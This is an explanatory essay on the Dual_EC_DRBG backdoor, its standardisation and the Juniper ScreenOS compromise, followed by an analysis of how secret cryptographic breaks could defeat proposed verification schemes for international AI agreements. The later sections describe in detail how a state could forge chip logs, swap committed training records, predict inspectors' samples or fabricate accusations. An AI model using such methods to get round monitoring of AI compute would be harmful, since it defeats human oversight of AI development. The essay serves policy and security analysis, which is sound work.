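Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that the NSA supplied and NIST published as a US standard in 2006. Many people had wrongly suspected the NSA of weakening DES, but it probably did weaken this generator, because whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that let them predict the output. In 2012 intruders replaced one of the constants in a widely used product, apparently to gain the same ability.

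Random number generators produce signing keys and the one-time numbers in many signatures. A computer collects a little physical randomness, and the generator stretches it into as many numbers as the software needs. Some become secret keys, while others are sent in the open, such as nonces, which a device uses only once so that nobody can pass off an old message as a new one. If the generator is sound, seeing the public numbers does not help an observer work out the secret ones.

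### How the backdoor works

The generator uses an elliptic curve, which here is a set of points (*x*, *y*) for which the two sides of an equation leave the same remainder when divided by a prime. A rule for adding points turns two of them into a third. Adding together *s* copies of a point *P* gives the point *sP*, whose first coordinate is written x(*sP*). A computer can calculate *sP* quickly even if *s* is very large, but nobody has published a feasible way to find *s* from *P* and *sP* on a well-chosen large curve.

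The standard specifies two points, *P* and *Q*. The generator holds a secret number *s*, called its state, and at each step it computes:

output = x(*sQ*), without its first 16 bits

next state = x(*sP*)

On the smallest curve in the standard, a coordinate has 256 bits, so each output has 240 bits, or 30 bytes.

Suppose an attacker knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, and sees one output. That output is the first coordinate of *sQ* with 16 bits missing. The attacker tries all 2^16, or 65,536, ways of filling them in, and uses the curve's equation to find the second coordinate. For the right candidate, multiplying by *d* gives:

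*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

The first coordinate of *sP* is the generator's next state. The attacker finds the right candidate by checking which one produces the generator's next few output bits, and can then compute all later output.

The whole attack fits on a small curve, *y*² = *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 with remainders on division by 17. Let *Q* = (5, 1) and *d* = 3, which makes *P* = (10, 6). Coordinates run from 0 to 16 and take five bits. The miniature generator drops the first bit, so 16 comes out as 0 and smaller numbers stay the same. Starting from state 6, it produces:

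| State *s* | x(*sQ*) | Output | Next state x(*sP*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The attacker sees the first output, 0, and knows that the full coordinate was 0 or 16. The matching points are (0, 6) and (16, 13). Multiplying (0, 6) by 3 gives (6, 3), so the next state would be 6. Multiplying (16, 13) by 3 gives (5, 16), so the next state would be 5. State 6 would give 0 as the next output, and state 5 would give 9. When the generator outputs 9, the attacker knows that the state was 5 and can predict the next two outputs, 10 and 0.

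Shumow and Ferguson point out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* that some *d* always exists because the number of points on the standard's curves is prime. Finding *d* from *P* and *Q* alone would require solving the problem whose difficulty protects elliptic-curve cryptography in general. But a designer can know *d* by picking a secret number first and computing *Q* from it, much as a dishonest prover can rig the constants of a Pedersen commitment.

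### From draft to withdrawal

NIST and the NSA worked together on two random number standards, one for NIST and one for the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). According to *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), the NSA provided Dual_EC_DRBG for both. John Kelsey was one of two NIST authors named on the NIST standard, which did not list the NSA as an author.

The generator also entered an international standard. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), in 2003 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had a draft without the generator, which 19 of the 24 voting countries had approved. The United States objected to the whole document and offered a 153-page replacement that included Dual_EC_DRBG, with the same *P* and *Q* that NIST later adopted. ISO published a standard containing the generator in 2005.

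In October 2004 Kelsey asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop that July, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was in essence the public key for some random private key. He also said that *Q* could have come from an open procedure, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and forbidden him to discuss it publicly. The private key Johnson described is the secret that opens the backdoor. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he had not understood at the time why this mattered.

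By January 2005 two people at Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had described the backdoor in a patent application, along with ways to avoid it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem to the ANSI group the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification. NIST added an appendix on how users could generate their own points but advised against doing so, and products that used other points could not be certified.

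In early 2006, academic researchers found a second flaw, a slight bias in the generator's output. The obvious repair, dropping many more bits from each output, would also have closed the backdoor, because an attacker would have had too many combinations of missing bits to try. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without making the change.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Ferguson described the possible backdoor in a short talk at a cryptography conference. That November, Schneier (2007) advised readers in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* not to use the generator "under any circumstances". NIST wrote to him that it was keeping the generator in the standard because it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would.

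Most cryptographers considered the generator dead. Then in September 2013 newspapers reported on documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. According to The New York Times, classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007 in a 2006 NIST standard. Researchers then noticed from NIST's certification list that dozens of commercial software libraries included Dual_EC_DRBG. It was the default in BSAFE, a library from the company RSA Security. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records that RSA warned developers on 19 September to stop using that default. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default.

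In September 2013, NIST advised the public to stop using the generator. It released drafts of a revised standard without the generator in April and November 2014 and published the final version in 2015, almost eight years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk.

### What is proved and what people infer

Anyone who chooses the points can know *d*, and anyone who knows *d* and sees enough raw output can predict the rest. In 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven others showed that the attack works in real software by putting points with a known *d* into several libraries and attacking TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. A cluster of 16 processors needed less than three seconds at worst to break a connection made by one version of BSAFE, and about 64 minutes for another. The attack on Microsoft's library took between one and three hours, depending on how much traffic the attacker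 had seen.

Whether the NSA kept *d* is an inference, since nobody outside the agency has shown that they know *d* for the official points. The evidence includes Johnson's email, the refusal to generate *Q* openly, the certification rule and the memos that The New York Times described. Two later changes also fit the suspicion:

- In the 2006 version, software could mix extra data into the state between requests, which often stopped the backdoor from working. A revision of March 2007 added one more update of the state, which made the backdoor work again. The official reason was to protect past output from a thief who stole the current state, but a simpler change would have done this without repairing the backdoor.
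- In 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal to send longer random numbers in the open at the start of TLS connections. The stated reason was weak, and the change would have cut the work of an attack from about 2^31 steps to 2^15. BSAFE offered it as an option.

Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive arm from 2003 to 2011, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. His account gives an innocent reason for the NSA to want its points in the standard, but does not explain why it would pay a company to make the generator everyone's default. The evidence for the payment is the Reuters report, and *The strange story of “Extended Random”* calls RSA's response to it an unclear denial. George also wrote that he had never heard of a proven weakness linked to the NSA, "just innuendo". As *The NSA, NIST and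 the AMS* points out, this does not deny that the agency planted one. Kelsey still described the backdoor as "alleged" in 2015.

Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the NSA planted the backdoor deliberately. Publishing *d* would prove that somebody had it, but the NSA cannot prove that it doesn't have *d*, because nobody can prove that they don't know a number. It could have avoided this problem in 2004 by generating the points with a public procedure, which would have shown that nobody chose them with a secret in mind.

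### How Juniper's devices exposed the generator

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, sold NetScreen devices that ran virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links between computers or offices. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the devices' operating system, that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic. It gave few details. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what had happened by reverse-engineering dozens of ScreenOS versions spanning nearly a decade.

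Juniper had said in 2013 that its devices were safe because they used Juniper's own *Q* instead of the NSA's and passed the output of Dual_EC_DRBG through a second generator, X9.31, before using it. The first safeguard works only if nobody knows the *d* for Juniper's *Q*, and Juniper has not explained how it produced that point.

The second safeguard never worked in the default configuration. The software was supposed to fill a 32-byte buffer with output from X9.31, eight bytes at a time, and stop when a counter reached 32. But first it ran a routine that gave X9.31 fresh starting values from Dual_EC_DRBG. This routine stored the raw Dual_EC_DRBG output in the same buffer and left the same counter at 32. The X9.31 loop therefore never ran, and the software used the raw output still in the buffer. Several experienced researchers looked for the error without finding it before Willem Pinckaers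 did.

The error first appeared in ScreenOS 6.2, the 2008 release that introduced Dual_EC_DRBG. In that release, Juniper also lengthened the nonces that devices send in the open when they set up a VPN connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least about 26 bytes of one output, so the old nonces would have revealed too little. The release also made devices generate nonces in advance, usually before the secret number for the same connection. An attacker who recorded a single connection could then often recover the generator's state from the nonce and run the generator forward to get the secret number. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. The researchers could not tell from the software whether anyone intended the result.

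In 2012 somebody changed *Q* in Juniper's source code and the expected answer to a self-test, which would otherwise have failed. Juniper then distributed the altered software to its customers until December 2015. If the intruders had computed the new *Q* from a secret number, as seems almost certain, they could decrypt VPN traffic they had recorded, without having interfered with it.

Checkoway and colleagues tested this on a NetScreen device they bought. They installed a *Q* whose *d* they knew, made VPN connections in three common configurations, and decrypted each one from its own recorded traffic. The test confirmed that the method works, but not that the intruders used it on Juniper's customers. No victims had come forward by 2021.

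Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) gives the fullest account of who was responsible. APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, made the change, according to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence. Juniper employees and a former US intelligence official said the Pentagon, a major customer, had insisted on Dual_EC_DRBG even though some of Juniper's engineers worried about it. The attribution is plausible but less certain than the technical findings, because the sources are unnamed and the article dates a second backdoor, a hidden password, to 2014, although Checkoway and colleagues found it in software from April 2013.

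### "Nobody but us"

In NSA jargon, a weakness that only the agency can exploit is "NOBUS", short for "nobody but us". Dual_EC_DRBG seemed to fit this description well. Outsiders could read the full algorithm but not use the backdoor, and no one is publicly known to have found the *d* for the NSA's points.

The Juniper intruders did not need that number, because they replaced the constant *Q* with their own and left the rest of the mechanism in place. If anyone had known the *d* for Juniper's original *Q*, the change would have shut them out of the updated devices. They might have noticed, but they could hardly have explained to Juniper how they knew.

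Intruders who can edit a company's source code can add a backdoor to a product that has none, such as the hidden password. But using that password left a small record on the device, although a skilled intruder could delete it, and outside researchers identified the password quickly once they knew to look. An intruder who wants to decrypt a sound product's traffic usually has to make extensive changes to its code, which reviewers are more likely to notice. Changing *Q* altered only a few constants, and the output still looked random to anyone without the new *d*, so no test of the output could have revealed the change.

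The takeover also exposed the side that had planted the backdoor, because US government agencies used NetScreen devices. According to Bloomberg, the NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the incident, but later said it could not find the document.

A state that put such a backdoor into the chips used under an AI agreement would run the same risk. A rival or a third country that got into the factory's software could replace the constant with its own and use the backdoor against either party. Inspectors could catch this by reading the constant from sample chips and comparing it with the agreed value. A chip's self-test would not be enough, because an intruder could also change the test's expected answer, as the intruders at Juniper did.

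### From predicted numbers to forged signatures

The same backdoor that allows eavesdropping on VPN traffic can also make forgery possible. DSA-type signatures, including the elliptic-curve version that the test-ban stations use, need a new secret number *k* for every record. Bernstein and colleagues note that an attacker who learns a single *k* can compute the signer's private key.

Here *x* stands for the private key, *h* for the record's hash and *q* for a public prime. The signature has two parts. The signer computes the first, *r*, from *k* and public constants, and the second, *s*, from this equation:

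*sk* = *h* + *xr* (mod *q*)

Anyone who has the record and its signature knows *h*, *r* and *s*. The only unknowns are *k* and *x*, so someone who has predicted *k* can solve for the key:

*x* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r* (mod *q*)

In this example, *q* = 101, *k* = 15, *r* = 22, *h* = 58 and *s* = 11, with *r* chosen for illustration rather than computed from *k*. The product *sk* is 165, and subtracting *h* gives 107, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 101. The private key is the number that, when multiplied by *r*, also leaves a remainder of 6. That number is 37, because 22 × 37 = 814 = 8 × 101 + 6.

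The attacker can now sign anything. If they sign a false log whose hash is 20 with the same *k* and *r*, the second part of the signature is (20 + 37 × 22)/15, which comes to 96. A careful attacker would pick a new *k*, because two signatures with the same *r* would show that something was wrong.

Suppose AI chips in state A sign their logs this way and draw *k* from Dual_EC_DRBG, and A knows *d*. If the chips also send the generator's raw output in the open, for example as nonces, A can recover its state, predict the next *k* and wait for the signature that uses it. That one signature gives A the chip's key, and A can forge the chip's logs until someone replaces the key. A does not have to open the chip or break the signature scheme, so B's experts could examine both and find nothing wrong.

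Signers can compute each *k* from the private key and the record instead of generating it randomly, as NIST's current signature standard permits. But the private key usually comes from a random number generator, and so do the verifier's random choices, such as which records to inspect.

### Why the warnings failed

Experts knew of the backdoor by early 2005 and the public knew by August 2007, but products were still using the generator in late 2013 and beyond. Part of the reason was internal to NIST. Kelsey says that NIST lacked expertise in elliptic curves and relied on the NSA for it, that the editing committee ignored or played down outside criticism, and that someone on the ANSI committee championed the generator. In his notes on an early draft, Kelsey pleaded for someone with "some actual understanding of these attacks" to check his text.

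NIST also put the burden of proof on the critics. They had shown that the designer could know *d*, but NIST kept the generator because nobody had shown that the designer actually knew it. Only a confession or a leak could have shown that, and the leak came six years later.

Commercial and government rules kept the generator in use. Companies wanted certification, and a certified version of the generator had to use the NSA's points. Developers who took a library's default settings might not have known which generator they were using. Certification also failed to catch faulty products. The laboratory that tested ScreenOS did not notice that X9.31 never ran, and a certified version of OpenSSL, a widely used free library, had a bug that made Dual_EC_DRBG fail every time.

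In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Each party to an AI agreement would need the same ability before accepting a cryptographic standard that another party proposes.

Removing a bad standard from a treaty could be even harder. NIST could withdraw the generator on its own authority, but amending a treaty usually requires its parties' consent, and one of them might be the state that planted the weakness. That state could ask for proof that anyone knew the secret, as NIST did in 2007, and keep forging records while the argument continued. The treaty could instead let any party suspend a constant whose origin nobody can reproduce, without having to prove bad faith. A state that wanted to disrupt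 verification could abuse this right, so the parties would need to agree on a replacement in advance.

The parties should also agree on how to choose constants before anyone proposes them. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) analyses an attacker who secretly knows how to break some elliptic curves and wants the public to adopt one of them. The attacker must find a breakable curve that meets the public's requirements, which takes less work when those requirements are loose. Generating the constants jointly would prevent any one party from controlling the result.

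Rival governments would probably examine each other's proposals more suspiciously than NIST examined the NSA's, since both agencies belonged to the same government. But ISO's members represented separate countries, and they still adopted the generator after the United States presented it as part of a more developed standard. In a treaty negotiation, states without their own cryptographers might likewise adopt another country's more developed proposal.

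## AI verification proposals since 2023, and how a secret break would defeat them

Since 2023, researchers have published several designs for checking whether a state is complying with an AI agreement. The more detailed ones combine cryptographic records with physical checks, such as inspecting chips or measuring electricity use. A secret break of the cryptography can make the records worthless, but it does not affect the physical checks. How badly it damages a design therefore depends on how much inspectors could establish from the physical checks alone.

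### Why the designs need cryptography

States resist inspections because inspectors who check compliance also learn other things. An article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on national security, gives the example of the test-ban talks of early 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so Washington asked for seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, given that every inspection was also a chance to spy. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

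The article then considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might need to know how many chips the other country has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same facts would reveal how quickly that country could mobilise its computing power and which data centres do national-security work. Even summary reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and future AI systems could extract more from the stored reports. Protecting these secrets would therefore mean less monitoring and more doubt about compliance.

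Cryptography could ease this trade-off, because a state can hand over fingerprints and proofs instead of the records. This requires the parties to be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, which the author calls "filterability" and regards as conjecture when the state is hostile. A secret break would make the trade-off worse again, because states that no longer trusted cryptographic evidence would have to ask for more inspections and could repeat the dispute of 1963.

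### Shavit's training transcripts

The first detailed design came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model of 2022. It relies on the fact that training a model leaves traces in the chips. During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts. The weights at any moment depend on all the data and settings used up to then, so they can serve as a fingerprint of the training run. The scheme has five steps:

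1. At random times, software built into the chip copies the weights in its memory and computes their hash. The chip stores the hash, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The prover keeps the copied weights.
2. For each training run, the prover keeps a transcript containing the training data in order, the settings and regular copies of the whole model. It gives the verifier only hashes of these.
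3. The verifier picks chips at random and inspects them. It checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the prover must produce a matching transcript inside a "trusted cluster", a set of isolated computers that both sides trust. The cluster checks the transcript against the hashes that the prover handed over earlier. It then reruns a few short segments of the training to see whether they give the recorded weights.
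5. If the transcript passes, the cluster checks whether the run followed the rules, for example on the total amount of computing.

The fourth step is a form of recomputation, and Shavit considers it an unsolved problem. Small hardware errors make two runs of the same training diverge, so the cluster has to accept results that are only approximately right. Researchers have also constructed false transcripts that passed earlier versions of the test. A state might use more computing on a false transcript than on the forbidden run. One of Shavit's remedies is to make the prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know which weights the chip will record.

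The physical part of the scheme compensates for weaknesses in the chips. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its attestation, but expects the attack to leave damage that an inspector can see. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Shavit estimates that catching any run of about 10^25 operations among ten million chips worldwide, with 90 percent probability and within 30 days, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

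Shavit wants the scheme to withstand government hackers, and considers stolen chip keys, supply-chain attacks, and chip software with a hidden way to switch off logging. But the paper takes the hash function's security for granted. It describes the original weights as the only input that matches the recorded hash, which is safe to assume only while nobody can find another matching input.

### The 2025 reports

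Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed an agreement to halt dangerous AI development. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and verify compliance by tracking AI chips.

Chip tracking can rely on physical evidence, cryptography, or both. In their earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart compare having inspectors count chips with having chips report their own location. In the second method, servers around the world send a chip a message and time its signed reply. A fast reply means the responding device is nearby, because signals take time to travel, and the signature identifies the chip. If a state can forge the signature, it can leave a substitute device in the declared data centre to answer the messages and move the real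 chip elsewhere. The servers would then measure the substitute's location and record it as the real chip's.

Scher and Thiergart also briefly discuss broken cryptography in an appendix, where they warn that highly capable AI systems could make trusted cryptographic methods vulnerable, including those designed to resist quantum computers. They think it is probably futile to design verification now that could withstand superintelligent AI. The history of cryptography suggests the danger could arise sooner, since IBM and GCHQ made their secret discoveries with human mathematicians.

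Interest in AI verification spread quickly in 2025. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had authors from more than 20 institutions, including a centre for research on nuclear non-proliferation.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, describe six layers of verification. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance alone, by showing that declared computing followed the rules and that no large undeclared computing took place. The layers depend on cryptography to different degrees:

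| Layer | Evidence | Dependence on cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Each chip's log of its own activity | High, because the chip must sign the log |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | High if the verifier receives only hashes of the data |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with declared work | Lower, though the readings may need signatures and the declared records need commitments |
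| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence (three layers) | What people reveal and what spies find | Low |

A secret break could defeat three layers at once if the chips, taps and sensors all used the same hash function or signature scheme. Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, which may be true if one sensor fails or one supplier is dishonest. The remaining three layers rely on people. Baker and colleagues say these would need relatively little preparation but that nobody knows how effective they would be, since much depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

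### Verification without a trusted chip

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, assumes that rival states will not be able to trust the same chip. It cites researchers who hid a flaw in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon without altering the layout. The paper therefore proposes a system in which each side relies only on its own processors and on simple parts that both can inspect.

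Network taps would sit on the optical fibres that carry data in and out of a group of AI servers. A tap hashes the passing traffic and sends the signed hashes to the verifier. A splitter, made of fused glass fibres that either side can examine under a microscope, gives the prover an identical copy of the traffic. The prover stores this copy and recomputes the hashes to check that the tap is not leaking anything else.

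Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The prover feeds the matching traffic into an isolated auditing room in its own data centre, where at least three sets of computers rerun the declared work. The prover, the verifier and a third party each trust a different set. The result leaves the room only if the sets' outputs match. Guards, cameras and sensors protect the equipment, and the system does not rely on seals or signing keys alone.

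This arrangement offers good protection against a backdoor in one country's processors but none against a weakness in the hash function, because the computers from all three countries would compute the same hash for two colliding records. Cankaya's threat model includes the world's most capable state hackers, but it covers attacks through chips, supply chains and physical access, not attacks on the underlying mathematics.

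In Cankaya's proposal, zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the auditing room, so that the verifier's computers would never handle confidential data. The proofs are still slow. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text, through a model with 13 billion weights took 803 seconds on one AI chip. That might be fast enough for checking small samples.

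*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent proposal. It discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and calls for research into methods that both countries can trust. Of these three approaches, a secret break would do the most harm to proof-based verification if the proofs are cryptographic. Joint research would make it harder to plant a backdoor, but a government could take part and still conceal a weakness that its own codebreakers had found.

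### What each kind of break would do

Forged signatures would let a state send false chip logs and locations. Whether these would deceive the verifier depends on where it reads the evidence. In Shavit's scheme, a forged log can deceive a remote server, but an inspector who reads the hash stored in the chip would find that it does not match the log. In Cankaya's system, a forger would also need access to the guarded fibre between the tap and the verifier to replace the genuine hashes.

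A hash collision lets the prover commit to two histories at once, much as Flame's makers obtained one signature for two certificates. The prover has to prepare both records in advance, so Shavit's transcripts are more vulnerable to this than the copies of the weights. The prover assembles the transcript, including the training data, and has some control over its contents. The weights are produced by training, and the chip copies them at a time the prover does not choose.

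The prover would probably need a stronger break, called a second-preimage attack, to replace the copied weights. This attack finds a different record that matches an existing hash. Nobody has publicly found a practical way to do this even for MD5, more than two decades after its first collisions were found. The new record would also have to contain weights that a plausible training run could have produced, because the verifier reruns part of the training.

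A flaw in a proof system could let the prover certify a false claim, for example that an approved model produced a set of answers. In Cankaya's main plan, the auditing computers would rerun the work and could detect the false claim. If zero-knowledge proofs replaced those computers, nothing in the audit would contradict a false proof. Some proof systems are also vulnerable because they rely on public constants that someone generates from a secret number and must then be trusted to destroy that number. Anyone who kept it could prove false statements, much as the designer of Dual_EC_DRBG could keep the number that opens its backdoor. Cankaya notes that other proof systems do not need this setup.

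A prover that can predict the verifier's random choices can keep its cheating out of the records and chips that the verifier will check, without forging anything. A predictable random number generator inside the chips would be just as harmful to Shavit's scheme, because a prover that knew when a chip was about to copy its weights could load a harmless set beforehand. Examining the signatures and hashes more closely would not expose the cheating, because they would all be genuine.

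Breaking a cipher exposes secrets, but it does not let an attacker forge anything unless those secrets include signing keys. In an AI agreement, the most valuable secrets would be model weights, training data and customers' conversations, and the verifier is the party most likely to benefit from reading them. Cankaya's proposal reduces this danger by keeping confidential data, even in encrypted form, inside the monitored data centre. A state that merely suspected a cipher was broken might still refuse verification altogether to protect its secrets.

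### A diversion in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how a break would affect recomputation. State A has declared 200,000 AI chips. It secretly takes 20,000 of them off permitted work and uses them for a forbidden training run lasting 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, the speed that Shavit's calculations use for NVIDIA's H100, and the run uses 40 percent of that capacity. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the run amounts to:

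20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about 200 times the computing that Shavit lists for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

State B holds a hash of the work that each chip did. It picks 30 chips at random and asks A for the matching records, which a trusted cluster then reruns. If B picks a diverted chip, A has no good answer. The true record would reveal the forbidden run, and a false record would not match the hash. Each pick has a 90 percent chance of missing the diverted chips, so the chance that at least one of the 30 hits them is:

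1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96, or 96 percent

For a given number of checks, the chance of catching A depends on the share of its chips that it diverts and hardly at all on the total. If A diverted only 2,000 chips, or 1 percent, 30 checks would catch it 26 percent of the time, but the same run would take 900 days instead of 90. B could also make 300 checks, which by Cankaya's calculation would find a 1 percent diversion about 95 percent of the time.

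Suppose that A can swap the committed record for a harmless one with the same hash. Whenever B picks a diverted chip, A supplies the harmless record, which passes the check. The chance of catching A falls from 96 percent to zero, and would stay there if B made 3,000 checks instead of 30. A could get the same result by forging the chips' signatures and replacing the hashes, or by predicting B's choices and diverting only chips that B will not pick.

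To make the swap, A still needs a harmless record that survives recomputation, so the record must contain correct results for work that the diverted chips never did. A would have to do that work on other chips or copy results from work it had already done. With ordinary collisions, A would need to prepare a harmless record for every diverted chip, since it cannot know which ones B will pick. This could use up much of what A gained, although Shavit warns that a state might be willing to pay double for a run that nobody detects. A prover that knew the secret number behind a Pedersen commitment could instead wait for B's choice and then prepare harmless records only for the diverted chips in the sample, on average three out of 30.

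The break also misleads B about how much it has learned. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is running such a diversion. If the checks work, 30 clean results should reduce this to about 1 percent. But if A can swap every record, clean results are no evidence against a diversion, and B's estimate should stay at 20 percent.

B does not know which situation it is in. If it thinks that a cheating A would have a 5 percent chance of holding such a break, then after 30 clean results it should still put the probability that A is cheating at about 2.2 percent. No number of clean checks could lower that probability below about 1.2 percent, because a cheating A with the break would pass them all. To lower it further, B needs evidence that does not depend on the same cryptography.

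### Evidence that could still contradict the forgery

**Power use.** According to Scher and Thiergart, a data centre with 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, so 20,000 chips would draw about 24. If A's false records show the diverted chips as idle, the readings on B's electricity meters will be too high for that to be true. But A can see the meters too, and would be wiser to claim that the chips were doing demanding permitted work, which would explain the total. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone could reveal what kind of work the chips are doing if a state is trying to disguise it.

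Electricity use might not reveal chips that A had moved elsewhere, either. A could split them into four groups of 5,000, each using about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so a state could probably hide each group among other computers.

**Traffic.** Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. If B's own equipment measures how much data leaves each group of servers, A cannot change the measurement by swapping a record later. Measuring the volume would also reveal much less than copying the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting the connections as well. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group but only a slow link to the outside. It could still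 answer questions in text, but it could not efficiently take part in a large training run, even if A forged the logs.

Cankaya proposes another physical test, in which the verifier fills a server's memory with random data and requests pieces of it within a short deadline. A server that answers in time has the data stored nearby, and while its memory is full it has no room for a hidden model. The test fails if the prover can predict the data, because the prover could then compute the answers instead of storing the data.

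Suppose A has forged the signed logs that it sends to B, but the chips still hold genuine hashes. In Shavit's calculations, each chip copies its weights about once every ten days, so the chance that a diverted chip made no copy in 90 days is about 1 in 8,000. If B's inspectors visit 30 random chips and read the hashes directly, they still have a 96 percent chance of finding the diversion. A could tamper with the chips first, but the inspectors might find the damage. Inspection is therefore a strong defence against forged signatures, but a weak one if A can swap the records, because A could supply a harmless record that matches the genuine hash the inspector takes from the chip.

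**Informants.** A few mathematicians could keep the break secret, but a training run on 20,000 chips would need engineers and technicians who do not work for a codebreaking agency. They might not know that anyone was forging records, but some of them would know what the chips were training and could tell B. Forged signatures and swapped records could not prevent that. Baker and colleagues also consider how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. A could reduce the risk by telling the staff that the run was legal, or by using only people it trusted. B could not assume that somebody would talk, since thousands of people kept Ultra secret for nearly thirty years.

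Inspection and informants would therefore be B's best evidence in most cases, while the meters would mainly limit what A could claim. But inspection exposes the most secrets. A state that wanted to protect itself against a secret break would have to ask its rival for the access that cryptography was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Fabricated accusations

The published designs concentrate on provers that hide their own cheating. A state with a secret break could also fabricate evidence that its rival had cheated, perhaps as an excuse to leave the agreement or impose sanctions. A third state could do the same to destroy an agreement between two others.

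B might not need to invent a forbidden run or know anything about A's models to make such a forgery. Under Cankaya's rules, a prover fails a challenge outright if it cannot produce the data that match a hash. Shavit likewise treats refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. Suppose B forges the signature of one of A's chips on a random number and presents the number as the hash of that chip's work. A cannot produce a matching record because none exists, so to an outside observer it would look like a state that had deleted the evidence of a forbidden run.

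A would say that somebody had broken the signature scheme, but a guilty state would say the same thing. In Cankaya's system, A could show its own stored copy of the hashes, which would not include the forged one. That would prove only that the two sides had different records, unless a third party had also kept a copy. A could also invite inspectors to examine the chip, which might clear A but would expose other secrets. Under the agreement described in War on the Rocks, a joint body would ask for access to a site when evidence suggested a violation. A state that could fabricate such evidence could therefore get inspectors into its rival's most sensitive data centres.

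False accusations are a danger even without forgery. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if it accepts every excuse, it won't deter cheating. Cankaya cites the mistaken American assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The parties would need to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations, but Cankaya leaves open what these should be. A forged record would be especially hard to handle because its valid signature would make it look unambiguous.

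B would take a larger risk by forging evidence against A than by hiding its own violations. A could store false evidence of B's compliance for years without suspecting it, but a false accusation would immediately show A a record that it knows is forged. A might not be able to convince anyone else, but its experts would conclude that somebody had stolen the chip's key or broken the scheme. They would stop trusting the scheme, and B would probably lose the use of its break. A fabricated accusation therefore makes most sense for a state that wants to end the agreement anyway.

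### A developer and its regulator

Shavit also intended the transcript scheme for domestic use, with a government checking its own companies. A developer that could forge chip logs might hide a training run that was banned or that it was required to report. If it could swap committed records, it might also show the regulator a harmless version of its training data.

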